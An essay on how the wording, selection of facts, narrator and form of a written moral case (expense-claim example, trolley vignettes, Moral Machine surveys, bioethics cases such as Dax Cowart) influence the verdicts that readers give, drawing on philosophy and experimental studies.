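# How the Written Description of a Moral Case Shapes Its Verdict

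## What a case description is and how it can settle a verdict

A case description is a written account of a situation that someone uses to judge it. Ethics committees, appeal courts, people in psychology experiments and language models rarely see the events they judge. They rely on a writer, who turns the situation into a description and leaves some of it out. They base their moral verdict, such as who is at fault or which act is permissible, on that description. They usually can't check the description against what happened.

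Several practices depend on written case descriptions. Researchers ask people or models to judge vignettes, which are short written scenarios. In casuistry, people reason from settled cases to new ones, much as common-law judges reason from precedents. Casuistry flourished in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it for medical ethics in the 1980s. A case repository stores described cases with their verdicts as precedents to guide an AI system.

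Casuists describe a case before they reason about it. In *Methods in Bioethics*, the bioethicist Arras (2017) sets out the steps. The casuist describes the case in detail, puts it under a heading such as "termination of treatment", and lists the rules of thumb that people usually invoke there, for instance that parents should normally decide for their children. The casuist then asks which paradigm case, on which nearly everyone agrees, the new case most resembles.

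Arras's example is Baby Boy Johnson, who had spent ten months in intensive care and whose parents demanded that the staff do everything possible. The staff could compare his case with the ordinary one, in which well-meaning parents decide, or with an earlier one in the same unit, in which the team had refused to perform painful and futile surgery that a dying baby's parents wanted. They judged Johnson's case closer to the earlier baby's, and they may well have been right. But Arras wrote the case description himself, and in it he describes the parents as "unsophisticated" and "denying the inevitable". A reader who accepts those words has already largely decided which case Johnson's resembles.

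### One expense claim, told twice

The following example is invented. A manager reports an employee's padded expense claim, and the question for the judge is whether she was right to report it. Here is the manager's side:

> Company rules require managers to report any false expense claim. Ruth, a manager, received a £500 claim from Tom, who works for her. Tom had charged for two dinners he never bought, which made 12 per cent of the claim false. He had signed a statement that all of it was accurate. Ruth reported the claim to the finance office. The company already owed Tom £60 from an earlier trip.

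And the employee's:

> The company owed Tom £60 from an earlier trip, and he had asked for the money twice. He then sent Ruth, his manager, a claim for £500. He signed a statement that all of it was accurate, and 88 per cent of it was; he had also charged for two dinners he never bought. Ruth reported the claim to the finance office without speaking to him first. A month before, she had let one of his colleagues correct a similar claim.

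Every sentence in both texts is true of the same events. The writer's choices differ at these points:

| Editorial choice | Manager's side | Employee's side | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty to report | opening sentence | absent | different facts |
| Tom's two requests for his money | absent | present | different facts |
| No conversation before the report | absent | present | different facts |
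| The colleague who could correct a claim | absent | present | different facts |
| The £60 debt | last sentence | opening sentence | emphasis |
| The signed statement | straight after the false dinners | next to the accurate part | emphasis |
| The size of the false part | 12 per cent false | 88 per cent accurate | equivalent words |

Most readers of the first text would probably side with Ruth, and readers of the second have reasons to hesitate. Readers of either text could work out that the two dinners came to exactly the £60 the company owed, but only the second text puts the debt where they are likely to think of it. The omissions also interact. Someone who knew about both the reporting rule and the colleague would want to know why Ruth followed the rule for one employee and not the other, but neither text gives its readers grounds to ask.

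### Description invariance

Suppose two judges read one text each and disagree about Ruth. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on the kind of difference between the texts. If one text contains a fact that bears on the question and the other does not, the judges had different evidence and may properly disagree. Emphasis and equivalent wording are another matter, because there the facts are the same and the verdict ought to be the same too. That requirement is description invariance. Let M(d) be the morally relevant content of a description d, and V(d) the verdict that a judge gives on reading it. Then, for any two descriptions d₁ and d₂ of one situation:

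> if M(d₁) = M(d₂), then V(d₁) = V(d₂)

If two descriptions of a situation have the same morally relevant content, they must receive the same verdict. The two tellings above do not test this condition, because four facts appear in only one of them. A fair test would include all four facts in both texts and vary only the order and the percentages. A stricter test would change only "12 per cent false" to "88 per cent accurate".

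In *Description invariance*, the philosopher Fisher (2023) begins with a perfectly rational judge who knows everything and so evaluates a thing the same way under any description. People know less, so she allows their evaluations to differ if they think two descriptions might refer to different things and that difference would justify a different evaluation. A student who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man can therefore admire Cicero's speeches more than Tully's without reasoning badly. But a customer who has just tried on a dress would be unreasonable to rate its fit higher if the shop assistant called it "the Givenchy one", because the brand name adds no information about the fit.

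The principle needs more exceptions for percentages. Fisher considers a basketball player who made 40 per cent of his shots, and so missed 60 per cent. People rate him higher when they read about the shots he made. Some of them may read each figure as a minimum, so that "made 40 per cent" leaves room for a better record. Others may take the wording as a hint about how he compares with other players, because speakers tend to mention the shots made when a player has made relatively many. Fisher's final version of the principle makes exceptions for both kinds of reader. By the same reasoning, someone who does not know how accurate expense claims usually are could take "88 per cent accurate" as a hint that Tom's claim was fairly normal, and "12 per cent false" as a hint that it was not.

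Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who made framing effects famous, had proposed a stricter standard. They held that a judge should make the same choice under two descriptions if the judge would agree, on reflection, that both present the same problem, even when the judge has not reflected. Fisher does not accept this without further evidence. She argues that comparing two wordings side by side differs from judging one alone, and that a reader may interpret the numbers differently in the two tasks. She grants that this part of her case is speculative.

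Her argument is persuasive about who deserves to be called irrational, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on the verdicts. Even if a reader is sensible to take a hint from the wording, the writer's choice of words still affects the verdict, and the writer may have chosen them carelessly or to influence the reader.

### Choosing the relevant description

The symbol M leaves open the hard question of who decides which content is morally relevant. The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe raised this question in the 1950s as an objection to the main systems of modern ethics, and O'Neill (2004) reconstructs her argument in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*. People plan an act, consent to it or blame someone for it under some description, and every act has many true descriptions. Kant's test is whether a person could will the principle of the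 act as a rule for everybody, so somebody has to state the principle before anyone can run the test. Anscombe complained that Kant never considered that a lie might have a relevant description other than "a lie", and she made the same complaint about Mill's treatment of murder and theft. If Tom meant to get his £60 back, his principle could be "charge an employer for meals one did not buy" or "recover a debt that an employer has left unpaid". Both fit what he did, and the test may well give different results for each.

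Anscombe's example is a man moving his arm up and down. By doing this, he pumps water into a cistern, poisons a water supply, poisons the people in a villa, and kills a group of war criminals. These are all correct descriptions of the same act, but they differ in moral weight. Imperial (2025) concludes in *Rething Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe* that an action can be good under one description and evil under another.

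Philosophers have looked for a way to pick out the right description. Barbara Herman, a Kantian, proposed "rules of moral salience", which people absorb in childhood and which alert them to the features of a situation that need moral attention. John McDowell spoke of a capacity to read situations correctly. O'Neill asks how we can know that such rules or such a capacity will pick out the relevant description rather than another true one. She also doubts Anscombe's view that Aristotelian ethics escapes this difficulty, because the difficulty should affect every approach that judges acts under descriptions. She seems right about that, so a reader cannot avoid the problem by changing moral theories.

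In an earlier essay, *The Power of Example* (1986), O'Neill had said that this work comes before applying any principles. "Our lives are not pre-packaged into cases", she wrote. She borrows Kant's distinction between determinant judgment, in which we start with a rule and decide whether the case falls under it, and reflective judgment, in which we start with the case and look for the concept that fits. A person in the middle of a situation has to do the reflective part first, and may not notice that there is anything to decide. The reader of a vignette can skip that part because the writer has already done it.

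Her remarks on novels apply almost unchanged to vignettes. A reader of *Crime and Punishment* can't reasonably wonder whether the old woman survived Raskolnikov's attack and someone else killed her. The text determines what happened, which removes many of the disagreements that real events provoke. Similarly, a reader of the manager's side can't reasonably wonder about Tom's colleague, though in a real hearing Tom would bring the colleague up.

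Cases from working life are also often described in the categories of a profession. Arras (1994), in *Principles and Particularity*, recalls that in early bioethics the doctors, nurses and social workers supplied the facts while the philosophers supplied the theory. His example is Mr. Jones, a "problem patient" who has HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis and keeps leaving his hospital room. Under that label, the obvious question is whether the staff may lock him in. Arras makes a similar point about the heading "maternal/fetal conflicts" in obstetrics. He accepts that such conflicts occur, but thinks the heading hides others, such as those between the mother and the professionals. Elsewhere he urged teachers of bioethics to stress the problem of "moral diagnosis", or working out what kind of moral problem a case presents, which has to happen before anyone can resolve it.

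A diagnosis still leaves us to decide what to do. O'Neill imagines coming to see a compliant, overburdened member of a family as close to a slave, or a young person's religious conversion as brainwashing. Deciding how to respond takes principles as well, even though such perceptions seem to settle the matter. Similarly, someone can call Tom's two dinners theft and still argue about whether Ruth should have spoken to him first. O'Neill also holds that we can reason about which description is right. She thinks there is no algorithm for finding it, but there are strategies, such as listening to the other party's reasons and thinking from everyone else's standpoint.

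### Does a case have a structure of its own?

Jonsen's account of morphology, if correct, would take away much of the writer's power over the verdict. *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (1991) divides casuistry into morphology, taxonomy and kinetics. Taxonomy lines a case up with similar ones and a paradigm, and kinetics concerns how one case shifts the judgment of others. Jonsen claims that morphology reveals an invariant structure in the particular case, whatever its contingent features, along with forms of argument that recur in every case of the same sort. He calls these invariant features topics. In clinical ethics, casuists ask each time about the medical facts, the patient's preferences, the patient's quality of life, and outside factors such as law and money.

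Wording and order are highly contingent features. So if Jonsen is right, a trained reader should recover the same structure from either telling of the expense claim, and description invariance would hold for anyone who had learned the method. Training would help, since a reader with a list of topics for workplace cases (the rule, the harm, the motive, the alternatives, the treatment of others) would notice that the manager's side contains nothing about alternatives. But the reader would still not know what alternatives there were, because whatever structure the case has belongs to the situation, and the reader has only the text.

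The history of a famous precedent is also evidence against a fixed structure. American courts and ethicists used the 1976 decision about Karen Quinlan, a patient in a persistent vegetative state on a respirator, to think about Claire Conroy, who had severe dementia and a feeding tube. Arras points out that the comparison depends on which features of Quinlan's case one considers decisive. If they are the vegetative state and the respirator, Conroy's case is different and treatment should continue. If they are the bleak prognosis and the poor balance of benefit to burden, the precedent favours withdrawing the tube. The Quinlan case first stood for the right to refuse treatment, but later readers focused on other features. A defender of Jonsen could answer that they were getting closer to a structure that had been there all along, but nothing in the Quinlan record would show whether they were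 doing that or had merely become interested in different features.

### Certain, or only more likely

The claim that a description predetermines a verdict can mean two things. In the strong sense, the verdict is certain given the text, so P(V = v | d) = 1. Putting the verdict into the wording easily produces this certainty. If "Tom stole £60 from the company" replaces the two dinners and the question is whether Tom stole, a judge who trusts the text cannot answer no. In the weak sense, the verdict is only more likely under one description than under another description of the same situation, so P(V = v | d₁) > P(V = v | d₂). Fisher makes a similar distinction about the hints that readers take from wording. A reader might treat "made 40 per cent" as proof that the player is relatively good, but more plausibly treats it as making that more probable.

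Moving the £60 debt from the last sentence to the first could predetermine the verdict on Ruth only in the weak sense. Vignette experiments usually measure this kind of effect by comparing the share of readers who reach each verdict after each version. Even a modest shift can matter where a majority decides. If 45 per cent of readers blame Ruth after one text and 55 per cent after the other, the majority verdict changes, although nine in ten readers might have given the same answer after either text.

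## Which facts and options the writer includes

Four facts about Tom's expense claim appeared in only one of the two versions, and readers of the other could not have worked them out by reading more carefully. Every case description leaves out facts, because no account of an event can be complete. The writer has to decide what is relevant, where the story starts and stops, what to treat as certain, and what the agent could have done.

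### From a situation to a case

Which facts a writer considers relevant depends on the question the writer already has in mind. According to Arras, the typical published case in early bioethics was a few paragraphs long. The writer gave the diagnosis, treatment options and prognosis, sketched the ethical problem and explained the care provider's position. Readers learned very little about how patients understood their illness, or about their families, money and earlier dealings with doctors.

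The case of Mr. Jones, the tuberculosis patient, fits this pattern. The writer doesn't tell us what staying in his room is like, or whether anyone has asked him why he leaves it. On these facts, the case is a conflict between civil liberties and public health, but with more facts about the room, it might have been about how hospitals treat people in isolation.

Ethicists also differ about what they look for in a case. *Understanding What Clinical Ethical Cases Are* (Saso-Baudaux, Henry and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods that clinical ethicists use into nine families. Some methods treat a case as a dilemma, others as a problematic situation or a story. The paper gives as a reason for the review that this choice plausibly affects which factors an ethicist counts as relevant. That is not one of its findings, but it makes sense. An ethicist looking for a dilemma can stop asking questions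 after finding two values that conflict, without learning how the patient got there, which an ethicist looking for a story would want to know.

Where a story starts can determine who seems to have caused the trouble. Tom seems to have caused it if the story of the expense claim begins with the two false dinners, but the company does if it begins with his two requests for £60. Where the story ends matters too, because a reader who learns that Tom lost his job may judge Ruth more harshly than one whose text stops at her report, even if she could not have known what would happen to him.

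Writers also remove uncertainty by stipulating that something is so. The trolley problem depends on this. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In one version, a bystander can hit a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander has to push a heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. *When killing the heavy man seems right* (Wiegmann and Meyer, 2015) describes a driverless train and nine railway workers. The workers won't notice the train because they are wearing a new type of hearing protection. Nobody can stop it by remote control. Carl, the employee who sees the danger, isn't heavy enough to stop it with his own body, but a worker on the bridge is.

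Nobody on a real bridge would have such guarantees. Let p be the probability that the man's body stops the train. If Carl pushes him, the man dies for certain and the nine workers die with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of deaths is

> 1 + 9(1 − p)

If Carl does nothing, nine people die. Pushing therefore lowers the expected number of deaths only if p, the probability that the body stops the train, is greater than 1/9. The writer has set p to 1. On a real bridge, someone who cared only about the number of deaths could still refuse to push because they thought a body would almost never stop a train. A reader can't give that reason without disbelieving the text. Some readers probably disbelieve it anyway, and an experimenter who sees only their answers can't tell them from readers who object to killing.

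Finally, the writer chooses the agent's options. Carl can push or do nothing, and readers don't consider that he might shout. The text about Mr. Jones mentions nothing that might make him willing to stay in his room. The question "Was Ruth right to report the claim?" similarly leaves out the option of talking to Tom, unless the text brings it up.

### Readers who know that they have heard one side

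A writer's choice of what to include would do less harm if readers allowed for what was left out. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether readers do this. They adapted six real legal disputes (two civil, two criminal and two about child custody) and wrote a neutral background paragraph for each, along with a short argument for each side.

The participants were 137 students at San Jose State University. One group, the "jury", read everything and voted individually on each case. The other students read only the background, or the background and one side's argument, and predicted how many of twenty jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The prosecution and the mother also counted as plaintiffs. The jurors made the same kind of prediction about other jurors. Everyone also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number,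 so a narrower range meant more confidence.

The researchers made the gap as plain as they could. They repeatedly told the one-sided readers that the jurors had seen both arguments and that the readings were assigned at random. They also meant the arguments to add no new facts to the background and no surprising ideas. In one case, a shop manager tells a union representative, David Thornton, that he may no longer talk to employees on the shop floor. Thornton refuses to comply or leave, the police handcuff him for trespassing, and he later sues for false arrest. Readers could already see from the background that the union contract allowed the manager's demand and that the shop had never enforced that rule before, so anyone who read only Thornton's argument could have guessed that the shop would cite the contract.

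The averages in this first experiment were:

| What the students read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of the 90 per cent range | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Both sides (jury) | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

In all six cases, people who read only the plaintiff's side predicted more votes for the plaintiff than people who read only the defendant's side. Because both groups were predicting the same jury's votes, their averages should have agreed. They differed by almost three votes, so at least one group did not allow enough for what it hadn't read.

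One-sided readers were also more confident than the jurors, although the difference in their ranges was small. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Readers of the plaintiff's side made larger errors than the jurors, but readers of the defendant's side did exactly as well as the jurors. The defendant's-side readers may have been lucky, because the jurors overestimated the votes for the plaintiffs by 9 percentage points on average, and a bias towards the defendant could have offset that error.

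In a later experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors delivering longer arguments for the two civil cases. Students who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes, those who saw only the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7, and those who saw both predicted 9.9. Students who saw one side were again more confident than those who saw both. They were slightly less accurate, but not to a statistically significant degree.

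The bias was greatest when both sides had strong arguments and the jury split almost evenly, and it was small when the jurors nearly all agreed. This pattern is tentative, since there were only six cases, but it is worrying for ethics because people tend to write up the moral cases on which they expect disagreement.

Asking students about the arguments they had not seen removed more than half of the bias in their predictions. Brenner and colleagues gave 149 Stanford students one side of each civil case and asked half of them whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. Predictions from students who had read opposite sides differed by 7.1 jurors without the question and by 2.7 with it. On average, the students who were asked expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. The bias therefore probably arose because students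 had not thought much about the other side, not because they had a low opinion of it.

These readers made a mistake, since their predictions had a correct answer and they knew their evidence was incomplete. A small part of the gap may be reasonable. The shop's lawyers explain that it ended its old policy because Thornton's visits took up too much time, which the background doesn't mention, though this new information can hardly justify greater confidence. The one-sided readers also predicted other people's verdicts and never had to say who they thought was right, so their own verdicts might have shifted more or less than their predictions did.

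### Stating the consequences in full

Writers of trolley texts usually describe what happens if the reader acts and leave the reader to work out what happens otherwise. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016), in *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, argued that this gives readers only half of the scenario. They gave each of 299 adults one of eight vignettes, which varied the setting (trolley tracks or footbridge), the act (pushing a person or operating a switch) and the text (the usual short version or a fuller one). The fuller text added that the only way to save the lone workman was to leave the switch alone, and that the five would then die.

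Among people who read a short text, 27 per cent (43 of 160) chose to save the five, compared with 83 per cent (116 of 139) of those who read a full text. The difference was even larger when the act was pushing someone, rising from 10 per cent (8 of 83) with the short text to 77 per cent (53 of 69) with the full one.

A careful reader of the short text could have worked out everything in the added sentences. The two texts therefore seem to have the same morally relevant content, and description invariance requires the same verdict on both. But the researchers also changed the question. Readers of the short text had to say whether it was appropriate to hit the switch to avoid the five deaths. Readers of the full text had to choose between "Sacrifice one workman in order to save five workmen" and "Sacrifice five workmen in order to save one workman".

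People who refuse to push a man off a bridge usually think they are refusing to kill him, not sacrificing five others for his sake. The second question gives them no way to answer on those terms. It describes letting five people die as a sacrifice made for a purpose, a description many opponents of pushing would reject. Because the text and the question changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The question could account for much of the shift, and if so, the "full" version introduced a distortion of its own.

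Kusev and colleagues interpret the result differently. They define saving the five as the rational choice and conclude that partial information makes people irrational. They also use their results to challenge the psychologist Joshua Greene, who had argued that decisions to push the man are slow because emotion conflicts with reasoning. After reading a full text, people who chose to save the five answered faster than those who did not. After reading a short text about pushing, people who chose to save the five answered more slowly than the others, as Greene would expect, but only eight people made that choice.

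### Adding options to the footbridge

The philosopher Peter Unger predicted in 1996 that people would become more willing to sacrifice the heavy man if the writer gave them more options. Wiegmann and Meyer first tested this with Unger's own texts, in which the man is on roller skates and the agent can send him into the trolley's path by remote control. They found no significant difference, but 83 per cent of readers already chose to sacrifice him when they had only two options, which left little room for an increase.

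They then used the text about Carl and the nine workers. In the short version, Carl could push the heavy man or do nothing. In the long version he also had four other ways to save the nine, which would kill two, three, four or five people. In a third experiment, each reader judged both versions, one after the other. These are the shares of all readers who chose each course, worked out from the published counts:

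| Version | Push the man | Do nothing | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, two options | 56% | 44% | none offered |
| Second experiment, six options | 52% | 17% | 30% |
| Third experiment, two options read first | 29% | 71% | none offered |
| Third experiment, two options read second | 74% | 26% | none offered |
| Third experiment, six options read first | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Third experiment, six options read second | 47% | 38% | 15% |

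For the second experiment, Wiegmann and Meyer set aside the readers who chose one of the four additional options. Among the rest, 75 per cent chose to push the man in the long version, against 56 per cent in the short one. This seems to confirm Unger's prediction, but the difference can arise without any change in people's preferences. If preferences stay the same, new options can only take votes from the old ones, and here they took a few from pushing and many from doing nothing, which raised pushing's share among the remaining readers. Someone who won't push a man but will redirect a train would do nothing in the short version and throw a switch in the long one. That person's views are consistent, and the change in their choice is a proper response to a new fact about the situation.

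The third experiment is harder to explain in this way, because the share who pushed rose from 29 to 71 per cent when the options increased. But the question had again changed, since readers of the short version now answered yes or no to a proposed action, while readers of the long version still picked from a list. Reading order gives a better comparison, because the two-option text and its question stayed the same. Of the people who read that text first, 29 per cent pushed, compared with 74 per cent of those who had just read the six-option version. The other four options were not available in the two-option text, so they could not be reasons for pushing anyone in it.

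The researchers suggest several explanations for why reading the long version changed people's minds. The varying numbers of deaths may have drawn attention to consequences, or the longer text may have made people think harder. Readers may also have taken a hint from the length of the list, assuming that the right answer was probably among the ways of intervening because there were five of them. Under the first two explanations, people may have been judging better than before, at least in a utilitarian's opinion. Wiegmann and Meyer conclude that the data can't settle which version brings out people's valid intuitions, because the answer may depend on the moral theory one already prefers. But a verdict that depends so much on what people read a minute earlier is weak evidence for any moral theory.

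### A third option for self-driving cars

The Moral Machine was a website where more than two million people made about forty million choices about which of two groups a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. The researchers inferred several preferences from these choices, including preferences for saving more people, younger people, women and people of higher social status.

Users who thought that a car should ignore a person's sex had no direct way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. About half had to favour one group over another, while the rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose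 equal treatment did so.

The two results are compatible. If someone thinks that sex should not matter but has to press one of two buttons, even a very weak reason is enough to decide the choice. The third option added no information about the accident, but it let people give a legitimate answer that the first format had excluded. It would be a mistake to treat the forced answers as a policy that people want.

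However, the new option was not worded neutrally. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who had run the original experiment, pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. Equal treatment could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second study, in which the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On the question about sex, 92.6 per cent still chose it. But support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1 per cent now preferred to save people who obeyed the law. So the first study had measured the combined effect of adding an option and describing it attractively.

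Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users. After judging thirteen crashes, these users could set a slider for each characteristic, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common setting for sex, physical fitness and social status, although the users' choices in the crashes had favoured people of higher status. But users still wanted to save more lives, and to save the young over the old, whereas about 80 per cent of the people in the first Bigman and Gray study had wanted children and the elderly treated equally. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices. That may have kept some users close to those choices, although almost all of them moved at least one slider.

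"Treat equally" also leaves open what the car should do. If it is heading towards a woman and can only swerve into a man, one of them will die whether or not it takes their sex into account. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the car could choose at random or always stay on course, and that both rules are impartial. Staying on course would kill the woman, and some people would not call that equal treatment. Readers of the earlier survey had endorsed equal treatment without having to decide who would die. When Paulo and colleagues replaced the vague option with specific rules, people still mostly preferred impartiality, and they found inaction the most attractive rule, not random choice.

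### Whether longer cases solve the problem

Loretta Kopelman, a philosopher who worked on medical ethics, objected in 1994 that casuistry is open to bias at every stage. Casuists have to choose cases, describe them, and compare them with paradigms. Each task requires judging which features are relevant, and people do this using general views they held before looking at the case. Some of these views are prejudices, and others are one reasonable perspective among several. A casuist who claims to begin with the case actually begins with these views, which are hard to challenge if nobody states them.

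Arras had already accepted part of this. He thought that casuistry needed less theory than its rivals, but still needed some. He advised teachers to use real cases, to make them long and richly detailed, and to present them in sequences. In 1991 Dena Davis similarly argued for "thick description", an anthropologist's term for an account that includes the context that gives an act its meaning. A case described this way contains facts that the writer had no particular use for, and a reader may put them together in a way that the writer did not intend. Real cases have a further advantage over invented ones, because the people who took part can object if the writer leaves out something awkward.

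Writers also have good reasons to keep cases short. An experimenter who changes one sentence in a short vignette can say what caused a change in the verdicts, whereas in a ten-page case nobody could tell which detail made the difference. The gaps in a short text may also be easier to notice. Many people who read the paragraph about Mr. Jones will wonder why he keeps leaving his room. A long account of his childhood, his drug use and the nurses' fears might seem complete without answering that question.

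Adding detail to a case makes it less likely that any particular fact is missing, but the writer still chooses which facts to include. In the expense claim, a text with all four of the missing facts would be fairer than either version. The writer could then add Tom's ten years of good service, or a warning that Ruth had recently received from her own manager, and either might change some verdicts. Readers may also assume that each added fact matters because the writer mentioned it.

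Experiments on one-sided evidence suggest that more material from one side doesn't make readers more careful. For the two civil cases, the average gap between the predictions of the two one-sided groups was 3.6 jurors after a short written argument and 4.9 after a four-minute video. This doesn't show that the extra length widened the gap, because the Stanford students had a gap of 7.1 with short written arguments, but the longer arguments clearly did not remove the bias. Readers did better when they had to think about the missing side, and the jurors had both arguments in front of them. If a judge can't ask for missing facts, a second writer who disagrees about what is relevant is probably more useful than more pages from the first.

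Even two excellent writers could not correct for which situations become cases. The staff treated Mr. Jones as an ethical problem because he kept leaving his room. A patient who is miserable but stays in his room causes them much less trouble, so they are less likely to ask an ethicist about him. Someone who learned about hospital isolation from a collection of such cases would read mostly about patients who broke the rules, however detailed each case was.

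## Who tells the case and in what form

One ethics case describes a patient, Mr. Jones, from the point of view of the people who treated him, who saw him as a "problem patient." Another narrator could have used the same facts and left readers with a different question. In *The Fiction of Bioethics* (1999), Tod Chambers, who taught medical ethics and humanities at Northwestern University, reads well-known ethics cases as a critic reads short stories.

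His argument starts with the cases ethicists use to test their ideas, which Chambers (2001), in a summary of the book, calls a narrative genre. The field's data therefore have narrators, openings, endings and characters, whether or not the writers gave these any thought. Chambers claims that an author's choices about them influence which moral theories seem relevant. This doesn't imply that the cases are false, since an author can take a case from real events and still tell it in a way that suits a particular philosophy.

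### Chambers's devices

Ethics cases usually have a narrator who stands outside the events and seems impartial. According to the book review *Unmaking the ethics case*, this worries Chambers because authors weave commentary into the events they narrate. Readers will take "Tom had grown careless about rules" as part of what happened, but if they read "Ruth thought that Tom had grown careless about rules", they can wonder whether Ruth was right. In literary terms, Ruth is a "filter", a character through whose mind readers perceive events.

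A narrator can also be closer to the events or further from them. "I reported Tom on Friday and slept badly" has a narrator whose motives we might ask about. "A manager reported an employee" could come from anybody, and it encourages readers to look for a rule for all managers. The second wording suits a theory of general duties better than one that asks what this particular manager owed Tom.

Chambers calls the time and place of a case its "chronotope", a term popularized by the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. Most bioethics cases happen in a hospital that could be anywhere. Chambers thinks this leaves too little detail for questions of social justice to make sense. If we knew that Mr. Jones's city had just closed its tuberculosis clinic (an invented detail), we might ask what the city owed him as well as whether the staff may lock his door.

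Readers learn from the opening why the events are worth reporting, and from the ending what remains to be decided. The manager's side of the expense claim opens with a company rule, so readers expect a story about obeying it. If the writer had opened with "Ruth had trained Tom herself", the same report to the finance office would look more like a matter between two people. Many cases end with a question that has two answers, and a reader who wants to give another answer has to reject the question first.

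Chambers also complains that ethics cases describe people so thinly that they are mere roles. Authors often name them Smith or Jones to make them seem ordinary, but those names are ordinary only in some communities. Virtue ethics, the view that we should do what a person of good character would do, is hard to apply to such cases because they include so little about character. In the expense claim case, for example, neither writer tells us whether Ruth is usually fair to her staff.

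Patients rarely speak for themselves either. "The patient refuses to remain in isolation" is the staff's summary of whatever Mr. Jones told them. If the writer had let him say "Nobody comes in here unless I ring three times" (another invented quotation), his leaving the room would look less like defiance.

These habits can favour one theory over another because theories need different facts to reach a verdict. An ethics of principles needs principles in conflict, such as autonomy (respecting a patient's own decisions) and beneficence (acting for the patient's good). An ethics of care needs facts about how the people are related and what they mean to each other. If a writer describes the conflict but leaves out the relationships, ethicists can't apply an ethics of care to the case. When they use that case to test both theories, the ethics of principles will seem to do better, partly because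 of how the writer told the case.

Chambers connects this preference to gender. He thinks bioethics acquired a male literary style while men dominated the field, and he associates that style with linear plots that build to a climax and with oppositions such as autonomy against beneficence. This seems the weakest part of his argument, since many women write linear plots and many men don't. But readers can reject his explanation and still agree that these plots and oppositions are common in the cases.

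### Dax Cowart's case in rival versions

Chambers gives a whole chapter to Dax Cowart. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas severely burned Cowart, then a young man. He asked his doctors to stop treating him, but they continued. He survived, became a lawyer, and went on arguing that they should have respected his refusal.

Chambers compared several published versions of the Cowart case. One author presents as fact what another presents as somebody's point of view, and others leave it out. Authors who want readers to see a conflict between autonomy and beneficence don't mention Cowart's mother, so readers can't consider what the doctor's actions did to her. Authors who want readers to conclude that the doctors were right to overrule Cowart include information that casts doubt on his rationality, while those who want the opposite conclusion omit it.

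Who states that information also matters. Two invented sentences illustrate this: "Cowart was in too much pain to think clearly" and "His doctor believed that Cowart was in too much pain to think clearly." The first gives a reader little reason to defend his refusal, while the second leaves room to ask whether anyone else examined him and what Cowart himself said.

An author might omit the mother in good faith, because she seems irrelevant if the only question is whether a competent adult may refuse treatment. That reason doesn't excuse omitting the evidence about Cowart's state of mind, which bears on whether he was competent. Someone who defends his refusal should include that evidence and answer it. Where the account ends can also affect the verdict. If it stops in the burns unit, readers are left with a suffering man whose wishes the doctors ignored. Continuing to his legal career may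 lead readers to think that the treatment was justified, although Cowart never accepted that his later life settled the question.

Chambers's comparison is good evidence that authors select facts to fit their conclusions. But he studied only the texts, so it doesn't show how many readers changed their minds. The reviewer objects that Chambers teaches people to read cases more critically without saying whether authors should write them differently.

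### Tone and time in case reports

The order of events is a central concern in Hurwitz's *Textual Practices in Crafting Bioethics Cases* (2012). He relies on literary critics' distinction between story, which is what happened, and plot, which is how a narrator arranges it.

One of his examples comes from Chambers and Kathryn Montgomery. A hospital colleague tells you about Mr. Kaufman, who came in for prostate surgery and wouldn't talk about his family. "Really odd", the colleague adds. After the operation, Mr. Kaufman revealed that his wife, his children and even his secretary thought he was on a business trip, and he asked the staff not to contact them. Now he is bleeding and back in the operating room. The case is plainer when told in the order of events. A man learns he needs surgery, tells his family he is away on business, admits this to the staff afterwards, and then bleeds.

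In the colleague's version, Mr. Kaufman's silence about his family is a clue, as in a detective story, and readers understand it only later. Hurwitz expects them to ask what sort of person Mr. Kaufman is and to notice the staff's unease. He thinks even the words "he tells us" suggest that Mr. Kaufman may be unreliable. In the chronological version, the deception comes early and readers never meet the worried staff. Hurwitz adds that other narrators would arrange the same events for their own purposes. Someone writing about how well the hospital works might focus on the nurses' observation and on how the staff, possibly the nurses themselves, came to dismiss it. In a legal dispute, the narrator might ask whether failing to follow up the observation was poor nursing.

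Hurwitz acknowledges that the two versions are not equivalent, and they differ in more than order. The chronological version omits the nurses' observation and the request not to contact the family, which surely matters to whether the staff may call his wife. Hurwitz also infers readers' reactions from the wording, as critics do, without asking any readers.

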